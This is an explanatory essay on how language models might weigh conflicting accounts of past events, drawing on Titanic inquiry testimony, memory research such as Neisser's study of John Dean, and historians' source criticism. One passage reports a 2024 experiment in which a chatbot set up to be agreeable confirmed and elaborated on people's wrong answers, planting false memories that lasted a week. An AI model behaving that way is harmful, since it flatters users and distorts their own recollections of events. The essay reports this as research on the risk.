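# How language models can be taught to weigh conflicting accounts of past events

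## Three kinds of account and why no fixed ranking works

The Titanic hit an iceberg in the North Atlantic and sank early on April 15, 1912. About 700 people survived. Many of them watched from lifeboats as the ship went down, but they disagreed about whether it broke in two first. Official investigators decided in 1912 that it had not, but when explorers found the wreck in 1985, it lay in two main parts. People now put questions like this to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which have to answer from conflicting accounts. Doing that well depends on knowing how to weigh a witness against a document or an encyclopedia, a problem much older than language models.

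The US Senate and the British government each held an inquiry within weeks of the Titanic's sinking. The Senate inquiry called 86 witnesses over eighteen days (*"Titanic" Disaster*), and the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry examined 97 in thirty-seven public sittings (*Annex to the Report*, 1912). The Titanic researcher Bill Wormstedt later went through both transcripts and sorted 92 survivors by what they had told the investigators about the ship breaking apart (*The Facts*, 2003).

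| Evidence to the inquiries | Survivors | Names |
|---|---|---|
| The ship broke apart | 14 | Bright, Brown, Buley, Crowe, Evans, Moore, Olliver, Osman, Poingdestre, Ranger, Ryerson, Scott, Symons, White |
| The ship sank intact | 4 | Dillon, Lightoller, Pitman, Woolner |
| Did not say, or did not know | 74 | Boxhall, Gracie, Ismay, Lowe and 70 others |

Wormstedt prints the witnesses' own words, so readers can check his sorting, some of which is a judgment call. Seaman Edward Buley, about 200 yards away in lifeboat 10, was sure the ship broke because "we could see the afterpart afloat, and there was no forepart to it." Emily Ryerson, a first-class passenger, said it "seemed to break in half as if cut with a knife." But quartermaster Alfred Olliver admitted that he had not seen the break plainly, Mrs. J. Stuart White offered only her opinion, and the steward Edward Brown, who inferred a break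 from a tremble in the stern, added "I might be wrong." Accounts on the other side are also hard to sort. Thomas Dillon said he had no idea of the ship breaking, yet he also described what he took to be the after part coming up again and going down. Fifth Officer Harold Lowe is counted among the 74, although he told the British inquiry that he was within 150 yards and did not see the stern settle back, which is some evidence against a break. Investigators never asked many of the others in the 74 whether the ship broke, so their silence shouldn't be counted for either side.

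Neither inquiry sided with the fourteen. The United States Senate Inquiry, in *Abandoning Ship*, acknowledged "many conflicting statements" but found that "the preponderance of evidence" had the ship sinking intact. The word "preponderance" is puzzling, since by Wormstedt's count the senators had nine witnesses for a break and three against. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Final Effect of the Damage*, stated flatly that "the ship did not break in two." The only reference for that sentence is to question 14075, which was answered by Charles Lightoller, the most senior officer to survive.

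Lightoller replied, in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Testimony of Charles H. Lightoller*, that the reports of a break were "utterly untrue" and that the ship "did not and could not have broken in two." "Could not have" is a claim about what a steel hull can do, which no one can see from the water. By his own account, the inrush of water held him against a ventilator and dragged him under, and he surfaced beside an overturned boat just before a funnel fell within inches of it. He said of the time that followed, "I do not know exactly what came or went." He then climbed onto the boat and turned his attention to the ship, yet he insisted that he had watched "keenly the whole time." Lord Mersey, the judge in charge, replied in the same testimony that he had heard "over and over again" of the stern settling back on the water, but that he had "a difficulty in realising how it could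 possibly be." Mersey seems to have been persuaded largely by his own sense of what was physically possible, and otherwise by Lightoller's confidence. Wormstedt suspects that the officers feared for their careers with the White Star Line, which owned the ship, though he concedes there is no way of knowing.

Teams under Robert Ballard and Jean-Louis Michel found the wreck on September 1, 1985 (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *1985 discovery of RMS Titanic*). The bow and stern sections lie almost half a kilometer apart, according to NOAA, the US ocean agency. Two pieces on the seabed do not by themselves prove a break at the surface, since a hull might also break on the way down. *The Break-up of Titanic* (Mengot and Woytowich, 2009), a progress report from a panel of marine engineers, treats the wreck as confirming that the ship broke near the surface, where the fourteen had placed the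 break.

### Recollections, archival records and secondary accounts

A recollection is what someone who was present later says they saw, heard or did. Lightoller's answer, given five weeks after the sinking, is one. An archival record is a document or recording made during or soon after an event and kept since, such as the inquiry transcripts or the newspapers of April 1912. A secondary account is a description of an event based on other accounts. Encyclopedia articles are the usual example, but the British report's page on the ship's last minutes is also a secondary account.

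The three kinds of account often contain one another. Marion Wright, a survivor, wrote to her father on April 16, 1912 that the ship had broken in two, so her letter is an archival record that contains a day-old recollection. The transcript of Lightoller's testimony is excellent evidence that he spoke those words, but it adds no evidence that he was right, and a reader who believes him because the transcript is "the official record" has confused the two.

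Libraries and schools usually divide sources into "primary" and "secondary". SLRC's *Sinking of the Titanic*, a library guide, defines a primary source as a document or object from the time under study, and lists as one the memoir of Colonel Archibald Gracie, a first-class passenger. Gracie also interviewed other survivors, and the second half of his book reprints extracts from the American hearings. The book is a primary source for what happened to Gracie in the water, but a secondary source where he passes on what other people told him about the ship. The labels depend on the question a reader is using the source to answer, so they can change from one page to the next. The British report is a secondary account of the hull, and a mistaken one, but it is one of the best primary sources for what Mersey's court believed in July 1912.

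### Why a ranking fails

Most fixed rules for ranking accounts fail in this one disaster, even though a rule such as "trust documents over memories" or "trust witnesses over encyclopedias" would be easy to write into a model's instructions.

Ranking official findings above recollections gives the wrong answer about the hull, and the reverse ranking gives the wrong answer about the lifeboats. The senators compared survivors' accounts of how many people were in each boat, and for boat No. 1 alone the figures ranged from ten to twenty-seven. Even when the senators took the lowest figure for each boat, the total was far above the number of people the rescue ship Carpathia had picked up. The witnesses were wrong about this, and the correct headcount appears in the same report that was wrong about the break. Going with the majority would also have failed, because the witnesses' errors ran in one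 direction and adding more witnesses would not have cancelled them out.

Secondary accounts are no more reliable as a class. Michael Poirier notes in Encyclopedia Titanica that books and articles from before September 1985 often described the ship as sinking in one piece. A rule that ranked reference works highest would have failed in 1984 and succeeded a few years later, even though what the witnesses said in 1912 had not changed.

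The earliest documents don't always deserve the top place, because they can credit an account to the wrong person. Poirier collected reports, mostly from newspapers, of 101 Titanic survivors who described the ship breaking apart, and he acknowledges that the press could mislead. One published account had John Snyder watching the ship tear apart, but Snyder wrote to his cousins, "If she parted in the middle I did not see it." Several Buffalo newspapers said Lawrence Beesley saw the break too, although Wormstedt notes that Beesley's own book has the ship sinking in one piece. Poirier concluded that reporters had mixed other people's stories into Beesley's. Some of the newspapers were right that the ship broke but wrong about who had seen it.

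Physical objects need the same care, because someone has to establish what they are and where they have been. The Reagan Library describes a watch that belonged to Colonel John Jacob Astor, who died in the sinking. The watch's provenance, the documented record of how it reached its present owner, shows that a witness named Ross made a mistaken observation in 1912. Here documents correct an eyewitness, the opposite of what happened with the hull. In both cases, we can ask of each account whether its author could see what it describes, what might have distorted the story afterward, and how it reached the reader.

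### How a language model meets these accounts

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Engineers train it on enormous quantities of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce this error. Over many repetitions, the parameters come to encode a lot of information about the world, because information such as the year the Titanic sank helps to predict the next word in a sentence about it.

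Training memory is what a model can state from training alone, without a document in its input. For the Titanic, the training text probably includes inquiry testimony, old books in which the ship sinks in one piece, and much more writing from after 1985. Training on all of this text changed the same parameters. The procedure does not require the model to record which page caused a given change, or whether that page was sworn testimony or a film review. Training memory also stops at the date when the training text ends.

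Everything else reaches the model through its input, the text it processes before answering. A supplied document is a text that a user or a search tool places in that input. In retrieval, a search tool turns the question into a query, scores stored passages by shared words or similar meaning, and inserts the best matches into the input. The score mainly measures relevance. Lightoller's denial and a description of the wreck are both highly relevant to "Did the Titanic break in two?", but their relevance doesn't show which is right. A passage may also arrive without its date or the notes that showed where its claims came from. Some tools favor well-known sites, which is a crude fixed ranking.

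The user's own statements are another kind of account. Suppose someone types, "My great-grandmother was in lifeboat 5 and always said it went down in one piece." That is a family's report of a recollection, two or three steps removed from the sinking, though it arrives in the same plain text as the question. Chat systems mark which parts of the input came from the user and which from a tool, but these marks don't indicate how good the evidence is.

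A knowledge conflict is a disagreement among supplied documents, training memory and the user's statements, or within any one of them. In the great-grandmother example, the user's statement conflicts with what most models will have learned about the wreck in training. If a model were given the British report and an article about the 1985 expedition, the two supplied documents would conflict. Training text that includes both old and new books contains a conflict even before the user writes a prompt.

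Developers can change how a model handles such conflicts by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. An example might contain a question, several accounts that disagree, and an answer that weighs them well. Training shifts the model's parameters toward answers of that sort. An instruction in the input, such as "prefer official reports", doesn't change the parameters and affects only conversations that include it. The effects of fine-tuning, including any mistakes, persist across conversations. If the official report is right in every example, the model can score perfectly by learning to always rank official reports first, which fails on the Titanic.

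### The task in four steps

To do better, a model has to do four things with conflicting accounts. The question as it stood in July 1912, when there was no wreck to settle it, shows what each involves.

1. **Identify each account.** This means establishing who produced it, when, and whether it is a recollection, an archival record or a secondary account for the question at hand. Finding the accounts can be a large job in itself. *Target definition for shipwreck hunting* describes a search for reports of where the German ship Kormoran lay, after its captain and its navigator had given inconsistent positions; archives in Australia, Britain and the United States yielded 73 of them.

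2. **Judge its reliability.** Buley was 200 yards away in a boat and described what he saw. Lightoller spent part of the time underwater, and some of his answer was an argument about what hulls can do. Historians have worked out further tests for documents.

3. **Find which accounts are independent,** meaning that they do not derive from one another or from a shared origin. The British finding cites only Lightoller, so his testimony and the report count once between them. Buley and Frank Evans, who both described a break, sat in the same lifeboat and had all night to compare notes.

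4. **Combine the accounts into an answer with a stated confidence.** Ten of Wormstedt's fourteen described the same odd detail, that the after part came back level or righted itself before it sank, and they had watched from eight different boats. An unbroken hull that was already standing steeply on its bow would have had trouble doing that. The survivors did spend days together aboard the Carpathia, where a story could spread, and two officers flatly denied this one. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how far each of these points should move the answer, but even a rough weighing in 1912 would have favored "it probably broke" over either inquiry's finding. With the wreck added, "probably" can become "almost certainly".

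## How recollections change and which ones to trust

Charles Lightoller testified five weeks after the Titanic sank. Many of the recollections a language model encounters were given much longer after the event, often by people who had discussed it with others. People notice part of an event, store part of what they noticed, and rebuild the rest when someone asks about it, sometimes using things they learned later. Psychologists have a fair idea of where errors enter this process, and they have found that more accurate detail survives it than many of them expected.

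To measure errors at all, researchers need to know what really happened. Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005) call it virtually impossible to judge a witness's account without some outside standard, so psychologists stage events, show films, or take advantage of a lucky find such as a tape. They can then calculate two different scores:

- accuracy = correct details reported ÷ all details reported
- completeness = correct details reported ÷ all details of the event

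A witness who says only "a ship sank" scores perfectly on accuracy and close to zero on completeness. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), in a review of research on memory for conversations, note that questioning methods that draw out more information typically make accounts more complete but less accurate. Accuracy matters for deciding whether to believe a reported detail, while completeness matters for deciding what to infer when a detail is missing. In the studies they reviewed, people who tried to recall a conversation minutes to weeks later produced on average no more than 20% of its ideas, so a witness's failure to mention a remark is hardly any evidence that nobody made it.

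### From noticing to retelling

Some details never get in. Noble, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, showed 300 British adults a video, almost seven minutes long, of a woman having a functional seizure, which can look like an epileptic one but needs different treatment. After a nine-minute distraction, half of the viewers answered 15 set questions about it. Only 45% of them were right about whether her limbs moved in time with one another. Nine minutes leaves little room for forgetting, so many of these people had presumably never taken the detail in, even though they knew that the study was about eyewitness accounts. (Some of the "errors" may be matters of judgment, since the five neurologists who set the correct answers did not always agree with one another.)

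According to fuzzy-trace theory, people can store what they take in as a verbatim trace, which holds the specific detail, and a gist trace, which holds the general meaning. Bialer and Brainerd (2025) use this theory to explain their results in *Deep distortions in faces and places*, and give the example of a robbery at a gas station on a street that has three. A witness who kept the verbatim trace can name the BP station and reject the other two. A witness who kept only "a gas station on Main Street" may say yes when a police officer asks about the BP station, and might equally have said yes to Shell or ExxonMobil. In one of their experiments, 118 students judged statements about who appeared in pictures of famous faces, and they accepted mutually exclusive names at rates that added up to more than is logically possible. Recognizing a celebrity isn't the same as witnessing a crime, but with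 witnesses too, a "yes" to a leading question is weaker evidence than the same detail offered unprompted, so a model reading an interview needs the question as well as the answer.

Recollections can also change through post-event information, which is anything a witness learns about an event after it happened. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began testing its effects in the 1970s. In her misinformation experiments, people watch an event, usually on film, and then encounter a false or suggestive detail about it, often in a question. A later memory test measures how many of them include the detail in their recollection, compared with people who never encountered it. In a famous version that she ran with John Palmer, viewers of a filmed car accident answered a question about the cars' speed. Those who read that the cars "smashed into" each other were later more likely than those who read "hit"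 to report broken glass, though the film showed none.

Witnesses also change one another's recollections. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people different films of what both took to be the same event. Each film contained details that the other lacked. After the pairs had talked, many people reported things that only their partner could have seen, without anyone needing to lie or apply pressure.

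A witness could in principle remember which details they saw and which they heard from someone else. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and people are bad at it. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that people often forget where a statement came from faster than they forget the statement, and then guess who was likely to have said it, crediting a remark about the law to a lawyer rather than a doctor, for instance. In one experiment they describe, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to a conversation partner were accurate. The most common errors were things the person had read before the conversation or had inferred without anyone saying them. These errors are hard to catch because the content may be true. Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus suggest that the mechanism behind false personal memories may also produce false historical ones, which is a concern for oral history.

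People can also remember a real experience as happening at the wrong time. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had first-year students write down the next morning how they had heard the news, as The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* recounts. They asked again more than two years later. Their chapter, *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992), in a book edited by Winograd and Neisser, prints both accounts by a student called RT. In the first, she was in her religion class when people walked in talking about the explosion, and afterward she went to her room and watched the television coverage. By the fall of 1988, she remembered sitting in her dorm room with her roommate when a news flash came on, and she rated her confidence in every part of this at 5 out of 5. The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened* says that none of what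 she remembered was accurate, which is a slight overstatement, because by her first account she did watch television in her room that day. She seems to have moved that real scene to the start of the story and forgotten hearing the news in class.

### John Dean and the tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, who had been President Nixon's White House counsel, testified to a Senate committee about the Watergate cover-up, the effort to hide the White House's part in a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings. Dean had no diary, so he had gone through a file of newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he was doing at the time of each story. Some writers called him a human tape recorder. The public then learned that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in the Oval Office.

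Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony about two meetings with the transcripts. The first was on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted seven men for the Watergate break-in but nobody higher up. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted, and told Dean he had done a good job. Neisser found that "hardly a word" of this was true. Dean also testified that he had warned Nixon that the cover-up might unravel, but the transcript shows he predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise." Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean forgot that striking phrase. Neisser argues that Dean remembered the meeting as he felt it should have gone. He doubts that Dean was lying, because the real conversation was just as incriminating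 as the one Dean described.

Tough questioning did not fix this. Senator Howard Baker repeatedly pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words. Dean first admitted that Nixon's pleasure at the indictments was "an inference of mine," but as Baker kept pressing, he supplied a sentence of thanks and agreed that it was close to the exact language. The transcript contains nothing like it. Neisser thinks the exchange may even have made Dean seem more credible, which should worry anyone who treats cross-examined testimony as stronger evidence.

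Dean did much better on the meeting of March 21, 1973. He had gone in with a prepared report, including the line about a "cancer" close to the presidency, and he talked for most of the first hour. His testimony about that hour matched the gist of the transcript. Haldeman then joined Dean and Nixon for another 45 minutes, and Dean forgot nearly all of that conversation. Nixon said several times that day that he could get a million dollars to meet the burglars' blackmail demands. Dean remembered this but placed it in a meeting on March 13. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling his chair back and leaning over to Haldeman as he said it, but the March 13 transcript has no such remark.

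Neisser found that Dean had the gist of a conversation only where he had rehearsed it or where someone had kept repeating it. That is a harsher verdict than the common summary, which is that Dean got the gist right and the details wrong. But Dean was right that there was a cover-up, that Nixon knew about it, and that the men he named took part. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that seems to be of one episode but stands for a whole series. He could check only two meetings, which is too few to estimate an error rate, but the case shows why a model should break a recollection like Dean's into separate claims. In 1973, Dean's claim that Nixon knew about the cover-up deserved a lot of trust, while his account of the exact words Nixon used to thank him on September 15 deserved very little.

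### Ten years of remembering September 11

Dean was one man with an unusual motive. The best evidence from a larger group over a longer time comes from *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015). Starting on September 17, 2001, the researchers surveyed people about how they had heard of the September 11 attacks and what they knew about them. They asked again 11, 35 and 119 months after the attacks. Only 202 people completed all four surveys, about a tenth of those who had returned the first.

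Six questions covered how each person heard the news, such as where they were and who they first spoke to. After 11 months, 63% of the answers matched what the same person had written in the first days. About 56% matched after 35 months and about 60% after ten years, so nearly all the loss of consistency came in the first year. A mismatch means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but a match does not prove that they are right, because the first report may have been mistaken. People hardly noticed that their answers had changed. Their confidence averaged above 4 on a 5-point scale at every follow-up, and after ten years it was almost unrelated to how consistent they had been (a correlation of .07, among the 92 people whose survey asked about it).

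People whose story had changed by the first follow-up were also more likely to repeat the changed version later than to go back to the original. If a model finds the same story in interviews from 2004 and 2011, the interviews may agree only because the person was repeating an error they had already made by 2002.

Memory for the public facts of the attacks changed differently, and almost everyone still remembered the central ones. Over the decade, the score for the number of planes fell from 95% to 88% and the score for the crash sites from 95% to 89%, while the score for naming the airlines fell from 88% to 56%. Hirst and colleagues had asked other people how critical each fact was to telling the story of the day, and they considered the airlines the least critical.

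The share of people who knew where President Bush was during the 9/11 attacks fell from 90% to 60% in the first year, then rose to 85%. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which shows Bush just after an aide tells him about the attacks, had come out three months before the third survey. Scores rose from 59% to 90% among people who saw the film and from 62% to 80% among people who didn't, probably because it was so widely discussed. So information people encounter after an event can correct their memories as well as distort them. But someone who answered correctly in 2011 may have been remembering the film, in which case their answer is no extra evidence for what the film showed.

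### Why some studies find 95% and others 53%

Recollections can be accurate even years later, though memory researchers seem to expect otherwise. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested people on verifiable real events, including a guided tour of artworks and a procedure for fitting respirator masks. Participants freely described what they remembered after delays of days to years. Between 93% and 95% of the details they gave were correct, regardless of their age or the delay. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*, reports that the study had 74 participants and that 68 memory experts, given a description of the methods, had predicted a median accuracy of 40%.

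Even at their best, participants recalled only about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science, and the amount shrank with time. Diamond, in *How accurate is our memory?*, also limits the finding to fairly "clean" conditions, with no misinformation, leading questions or similar events to confuse with the one in question. Real disputes about the past rarely meet all of these conditions.

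In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015) showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft. About half an hour later, and again after a week, the students wrote down what they remembered, with instructions not to guess. Their accounts were 87% accurate the first time and 86% the second.

| Study | Task | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
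| Diamond and colleagues | Describe freely an event one took part in | Days to years | 93–95% of reported details correct |
| Krix and colleagues | Write an account of a short film, without guessing | Half an hour; one week | 87%; 86% of reported details correct |
| Noble and colleagues | Answer 15 set questions about a video | Nine minutes; two weeks; seven weeks | 67%; 59%; 53% of answers correct |
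| Hirst and colleagues | Answer six questions about hearing the news | 11, 35 and 119 months | 63%; about 56%; about 60% of answers match the first report |

The spread depends mainly on whether the witness or the questioner picks the details. In free recall, people can leave out whatever they are unsure of, so forgetting makes the account shorter, and the accuracy of what remains can hold steady. Set questions take that choice away. The seizure study covered 15 features that matter to a neurologist, whether or not a lay viewer would have mentioned them. Memory for some of those features faded fast. Just after the video, 85% of people were right that the woman's eyes were closed, compared with 58% after two weeks and 41% after seven.

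Delay therefore harms answers to questions more than it harms volunteered accounts. The material also matters, since taking part in an event is different from watching a stranger on a screen. The numbers in the last row of the table measure agreement with an earlier report, not accuracy. A model should not apply an average such as "witnesses are 80% accurate" from one case to another. It would do better to check whether the witness volunteered the detail or gave it in answer to a question.

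### Consistency, confidence and reasons

When a witness tells a story twice, the two versions can differ in more than one way. Krix and colleagues sorted each detail by whether the students had given it in both interviews or only one.

| Detail | Actually correct | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Given both times | 92% | 55% |
| Given the first time only | 86% | 38% |
| New in the second interview | 86% | 29% |
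| Contradicting the first interview (later version scored) | 40% | 25% |

The estimates came from 81 experienced Dutch detectives, who underestimated the witnesses' accuracy on every line. Their biggest mistake was to treat new details as almost as suspect as contradictions. New details were nearly as accurate as repeated ones, and every student produced some. One explanation is that different moments and questions offer different cues, so a witness can recall a detail one week that they couldn't recall the week before.

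Contradictions made up about 3% of what students said in the second interview. Contradicted details were less likely to be accurate, and students who contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate in the rest of what they said (a moderate correlation of −.32). The number of new details did not predict overall accuracy.

Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, tested the same question under tighter control. Students studied 60 simple drawings and then listed as many as they could remember, more than once. About 90% of the items they repeated were correct, compared with 63% to 73% of the items they listed only once. It made no real difference whether an unrepeated item appeared in an earlier or later list. Students whose lists varied more were also less accurate on the items they did repeat. The accuracy gap between repeated and new items was larger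 than in the theft study, but listing drawings is very different from giving testimony, so it is uncertain how much to discount new items. Both studies support discounting an outright contradiction heavily and an addition only a little.

The exception to that leniency is a new detail that first appears after the witness could have picked it up elsewhere, which deserves much less trust. About half of the detectives said they distrusted new details because of outside influence, such as press reports or talk among witnesses. That worry was misplaced in this study, because Krix's team had told the students not to discuss the film, but it would be reasonable in a case that had been front-page news all week.

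Whether confidence is a sign of accuracy is more disputed. The psychologist John Wixted and his colleagues have argued that a confident witness is usually right if the test is the first one, nothing has contaminated the memory beforehand, and the test is fair. In a fair police lineup, for example, everyone fits the description of the culprit, so the suspect does not stand out. The seizure study found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy (correlations of .16 at two weeks and .33 at seven), but it does not refute Wixted's claim, which is about confidence in one particular identification. Each viewer in the study gave a single rating for all 15 answers, weeks after the video, and half of them had already answered the questions once.

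A better challenge comes from Windsor, Dering and Donaldson (2026), in *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*. Students studied photographs of landscapes, then tried to pick the familiar one from each of a series of pairs and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence averaged 63 when they had the feeling of remembering the picture and 28 when they did not, but it averaged 50 for correct choices and 41 for wrong ones. Their confidence therefore followed how the memory felt far more closely than whether it was right. The test was hard, though, with some decoys built to resemble other pictures the students had seen, and Wixted's side would say that confidence misleads in exactly these conditions.

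On balance, a witness's "I'm sure" is some evidence of accuracy when the witness says it to the first person who asks, an hour after the event, but very weak evidence when it appears in a memoir, as RT and the September 11 respondents show. Written sources seldom record how sure a witness was at the start, so a model will usually have only later, less useful statements of confidence.

People's reasons for believing a memory may indicate its accuracy better than their confidence does. In *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time*, Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues (2025) had 421 people recall lists of words and explain, for each word, why they thought it had been on the list. The explanations were a fairly reliable guide to accuracy, and they were as detailed after a day as after a minute and a half. The equivalent in testimony would be a witness explaining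 how they know something ("I remember because I had just looked at my watch"). But a day is a short delay, and Dean's rolling chair shows that vivid supporting detail can mislead.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

Language models can also alter people's recollections. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues, including Loftus, showed people a video of a robbery and then questioned them about it. Some of the questions assumed things the video did not show. Some participants answered on a survey form, and others talked to a language-model chatbot that agreed with wrong answers and elaborated on them. The chatbot produced more false memories than the form did, and these were still present a week later. The researchers had set the chatbot up to be agreeable, so the experiment shows that such an interviewer can cause false memories but not how often an ordinary one does.

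This risk arises in everyday use, because a person may describe a half-remembered accident to a chatbot long before talking to an insurer or the police. The chatbot can safely ask "What do you remember about the other car?", but "Was the other car speeding when it ran the light?" supplies two details that the user may later mistake for their own memories. A model that helps someone write down what they saw should first let them describe it in their own words, keep that text unchanged, and hold back anything it knows from other sources until they have finished. Asking for more detail than the person has offered can also distort their account, as Baker's questions did with Dean's.

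### What to extract from a recollection

A model can extract five facts about a recollection before weighing it. Dean's claim that Nixon called a million dollars "no problem" on March 13, 1973, is a good worked example because a reader in the summer of 1973 could have identified all five without the tapes.

| Fact | How to use it | Dean's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between event and account | Treat the first weeks and months as the costliest; the difference between three years and ten is small | About three months |
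| First recorded version | Prefer it to later versions where they conflict | His written statement to the committee |
| Retellings | Do not count them as new evidence; look for contradictions | Repeated under cross-examination, with the chair added |
| Exposure to other accounts | Discount details that the person could have picked up elsewhere | Worked from a file of press clippings |
| Central or peripheral detail | Trust the core of the story more than names, dates and wording | Willingness to pay is central; the date and the exact words are not |

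These entries would have supported "Nixon probably said that he could find the money" and left the date open, which roughly matches what the tapes showed. The table does not show that Dean wished he had warned Nixon in September, so a witness's interest in how the story comes out has to be assessed separately.

Most of the rows will often be empty. In the previous section, a user's great-grandmother "always said" that the Titanic went down in one piece. "Always" suggests she told the story many times, and for most of her life newspapers and books made the same claim. The user has not said when she first told the story or whether anyone wrote it down. A model should leave those rows blank and ask whether the family has a letter from 1912.

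## How historians test a document

Suppose the family does find a letter, dated April 20, 1912, in which the great-grandmother describes the ship going down in one piece. Before asking whether she was right, a historian would establish whether she really wrote it, whether she wrote it on that date, and where it has been since. Historians call this kind of work source criticism, their procedure for deciding what a source is, where it came from and what it can prove.

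Historians took much of their method for testing documents from philologists, the scholars who worked out whether a medieval poem was by its supposed author and which surviving version was the most reliable. Richard Evans explains in *In Defence of History* that Leopold von Ranke brought these methods into modern history and wanted every document checked for consistency with itself and with other documents. Ranke's first book, in 1824, came with a separate volume criticizing earlier historians of the same period. Ernst Bernheim wrote a German textbook on the methods in 1889, and Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos wrote a French one in 1898. Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier teach the same tests in *From Reliable Sources* (2001), but with more doubt about how much they can establish.

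### Is the document what it appears to be?

The first stage, which Langlois and Seignobos called external criticism, covers who made a document, when and where they made it, whether anyone has altered the text, and who has had custody of it. In the 1860s the forger Denis Vrain-Lucas sold the French mathematician Michel Chasles letters supposedly signed by Cleopatra, Mary Magdalene and the Gallic chieftain Vercingetorix, all written in French, a language that did not exist when they lived. Better forgers tend to give themselves away with smaller anachronisms, such as a word, a style of handwriting or a legal formula that did not exist at the supposed date.

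Historians can often work out a range of dates for an undated document. The author wrote it after the latest event it shows knowledge of, and probably before the next event that anyone writing on the subject would have mentioned. If the great-grandmother's letter mentions the British inquiry's finding, she did not write it in April. Historians also look for borrowed passages. Einhard, who wrote a life of Charlemagne in the ninth century, took some phrases from the Roman biographer Suetonius, so those phrases are not evidence about the ninth century.

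Some of these tests are hard for a language model. If the user types the letter into a chat, the model can't examine the paper or the handwriting and can check only the wording and the facts. It can still ask the user for a photograph and for the name of whoever kept the letter.

A document that passes these tests is authentic, meaning that its origin is certain, but everything it says could still be wrong.

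### Should a reader believe it?

Internal criticism, the second stage, deals with content. Historians judge each claim separately, because someone can report the date of a sale honestly and lie about the price.

Historians ask whether the author could have known what the document reports. Even a general describing his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him. A single person can't observe some facts, such as the number of dead, so historians have to ask how the author arrived at them.

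Historians also ask whether the author was willing to tell the truth. People distort the truth for money, out of loyalty or vanity, to please their readers, or to improve a story. Langlois and Seignobos warn that historians must consider what the author thought was in their own interest. Charles IX of France said that he had organized the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572. They regarded this as a false boast, though a modern reader might take it for a confession and therefore believe it.

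Historians also consider when the author wrote, and for whom. Langlois and Seignobos wanted them to treat memoirs as second-hand documents, even when the author had witnessed the events. That seems too strict for the core of a story, given how much accurate detail people can volunteer years later, but about right for dates and exact words. The audience explains a lot of insincere language. Medieval churchmen protested by convention that they were unworthy of the offices they were about to accept, and for a long time historians mistook this for real humility.

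A claim deserves extra trust when its author has little reason to lie about it, either because it damages their own case or because they mention it only in passing. The historian Louis Gottschalk gave the example of a coffee advertisement. A reader may doubt the price, and whether every reliable grocer stocks the brand, but can be fairly sure that the brand exists.

Retellings have distorted these rules. A list of seven, often quoted from Howell and Prevenier as the method of Bernheim and of Langlois and Seignobos, allows a historian to trust a whole source if outside evidence confirms parts of it and the rest can't be checked. Langlois and Seignobos argued nearly the opposite. They wanted historians to stop dividing authors into the trustworthy and the untrustworthy and then believing everything the first group wrote. A model that learned source criticism from the list would learn to trust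 claims it can't check because other parts of the same source were confirmed.

### Reports and remnants

Bernheim also distinguished documents that report an event from those left over from it. A diary entry about buying a horse is a report. The receipt is a remnant because it was part of the sale, and it is usually better evidence because the seller did not write it to impress later readers. But a remnant is evidence for a narrower claim. An order to attack at dawn proves that someone gave the order, but not that anyone obeyed it.

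The same document can be both a remnant and a report. If a military order begins by describing the enemy's position, that description is a report and may be wrong. Sound recordings and transcripts, such as the transcript of Lightoller's testimony, are remnants of what people said but only reports of what they were talking about.

### Robert Kennedy's memoir and the secret tapes

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. For nearly two weeks President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers known as the ExComm debated whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. The president chose a blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, gave the best-known inside account in *Thirteen Days* (1969). He describes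 himself as a supporter of the blockade who could not accept a surprise attack on a small country.

The book has a problem at the external stage, because Kennedy was not the only participant who shaped its text. He drafted it in 1967 and was assassinated the following June, before it came out. Ted Sorensen, the president's counsel, who had sat in the same meetings, edited and completed it. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had cut the explicit statement that the removal of American missiles from Turkey was part of the deal, which was one of the most important facts of the crisis.

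It comes with two endorsements. Harold Macmillan, a former British prime minister, praises its "equal accuracy and objectiveness" in an introduction, but he was not at the meetings. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was there and confirms that Kennedy "strongly supported the quarantine," the official word for the blockade, but McNamara had his own reputation to protect.

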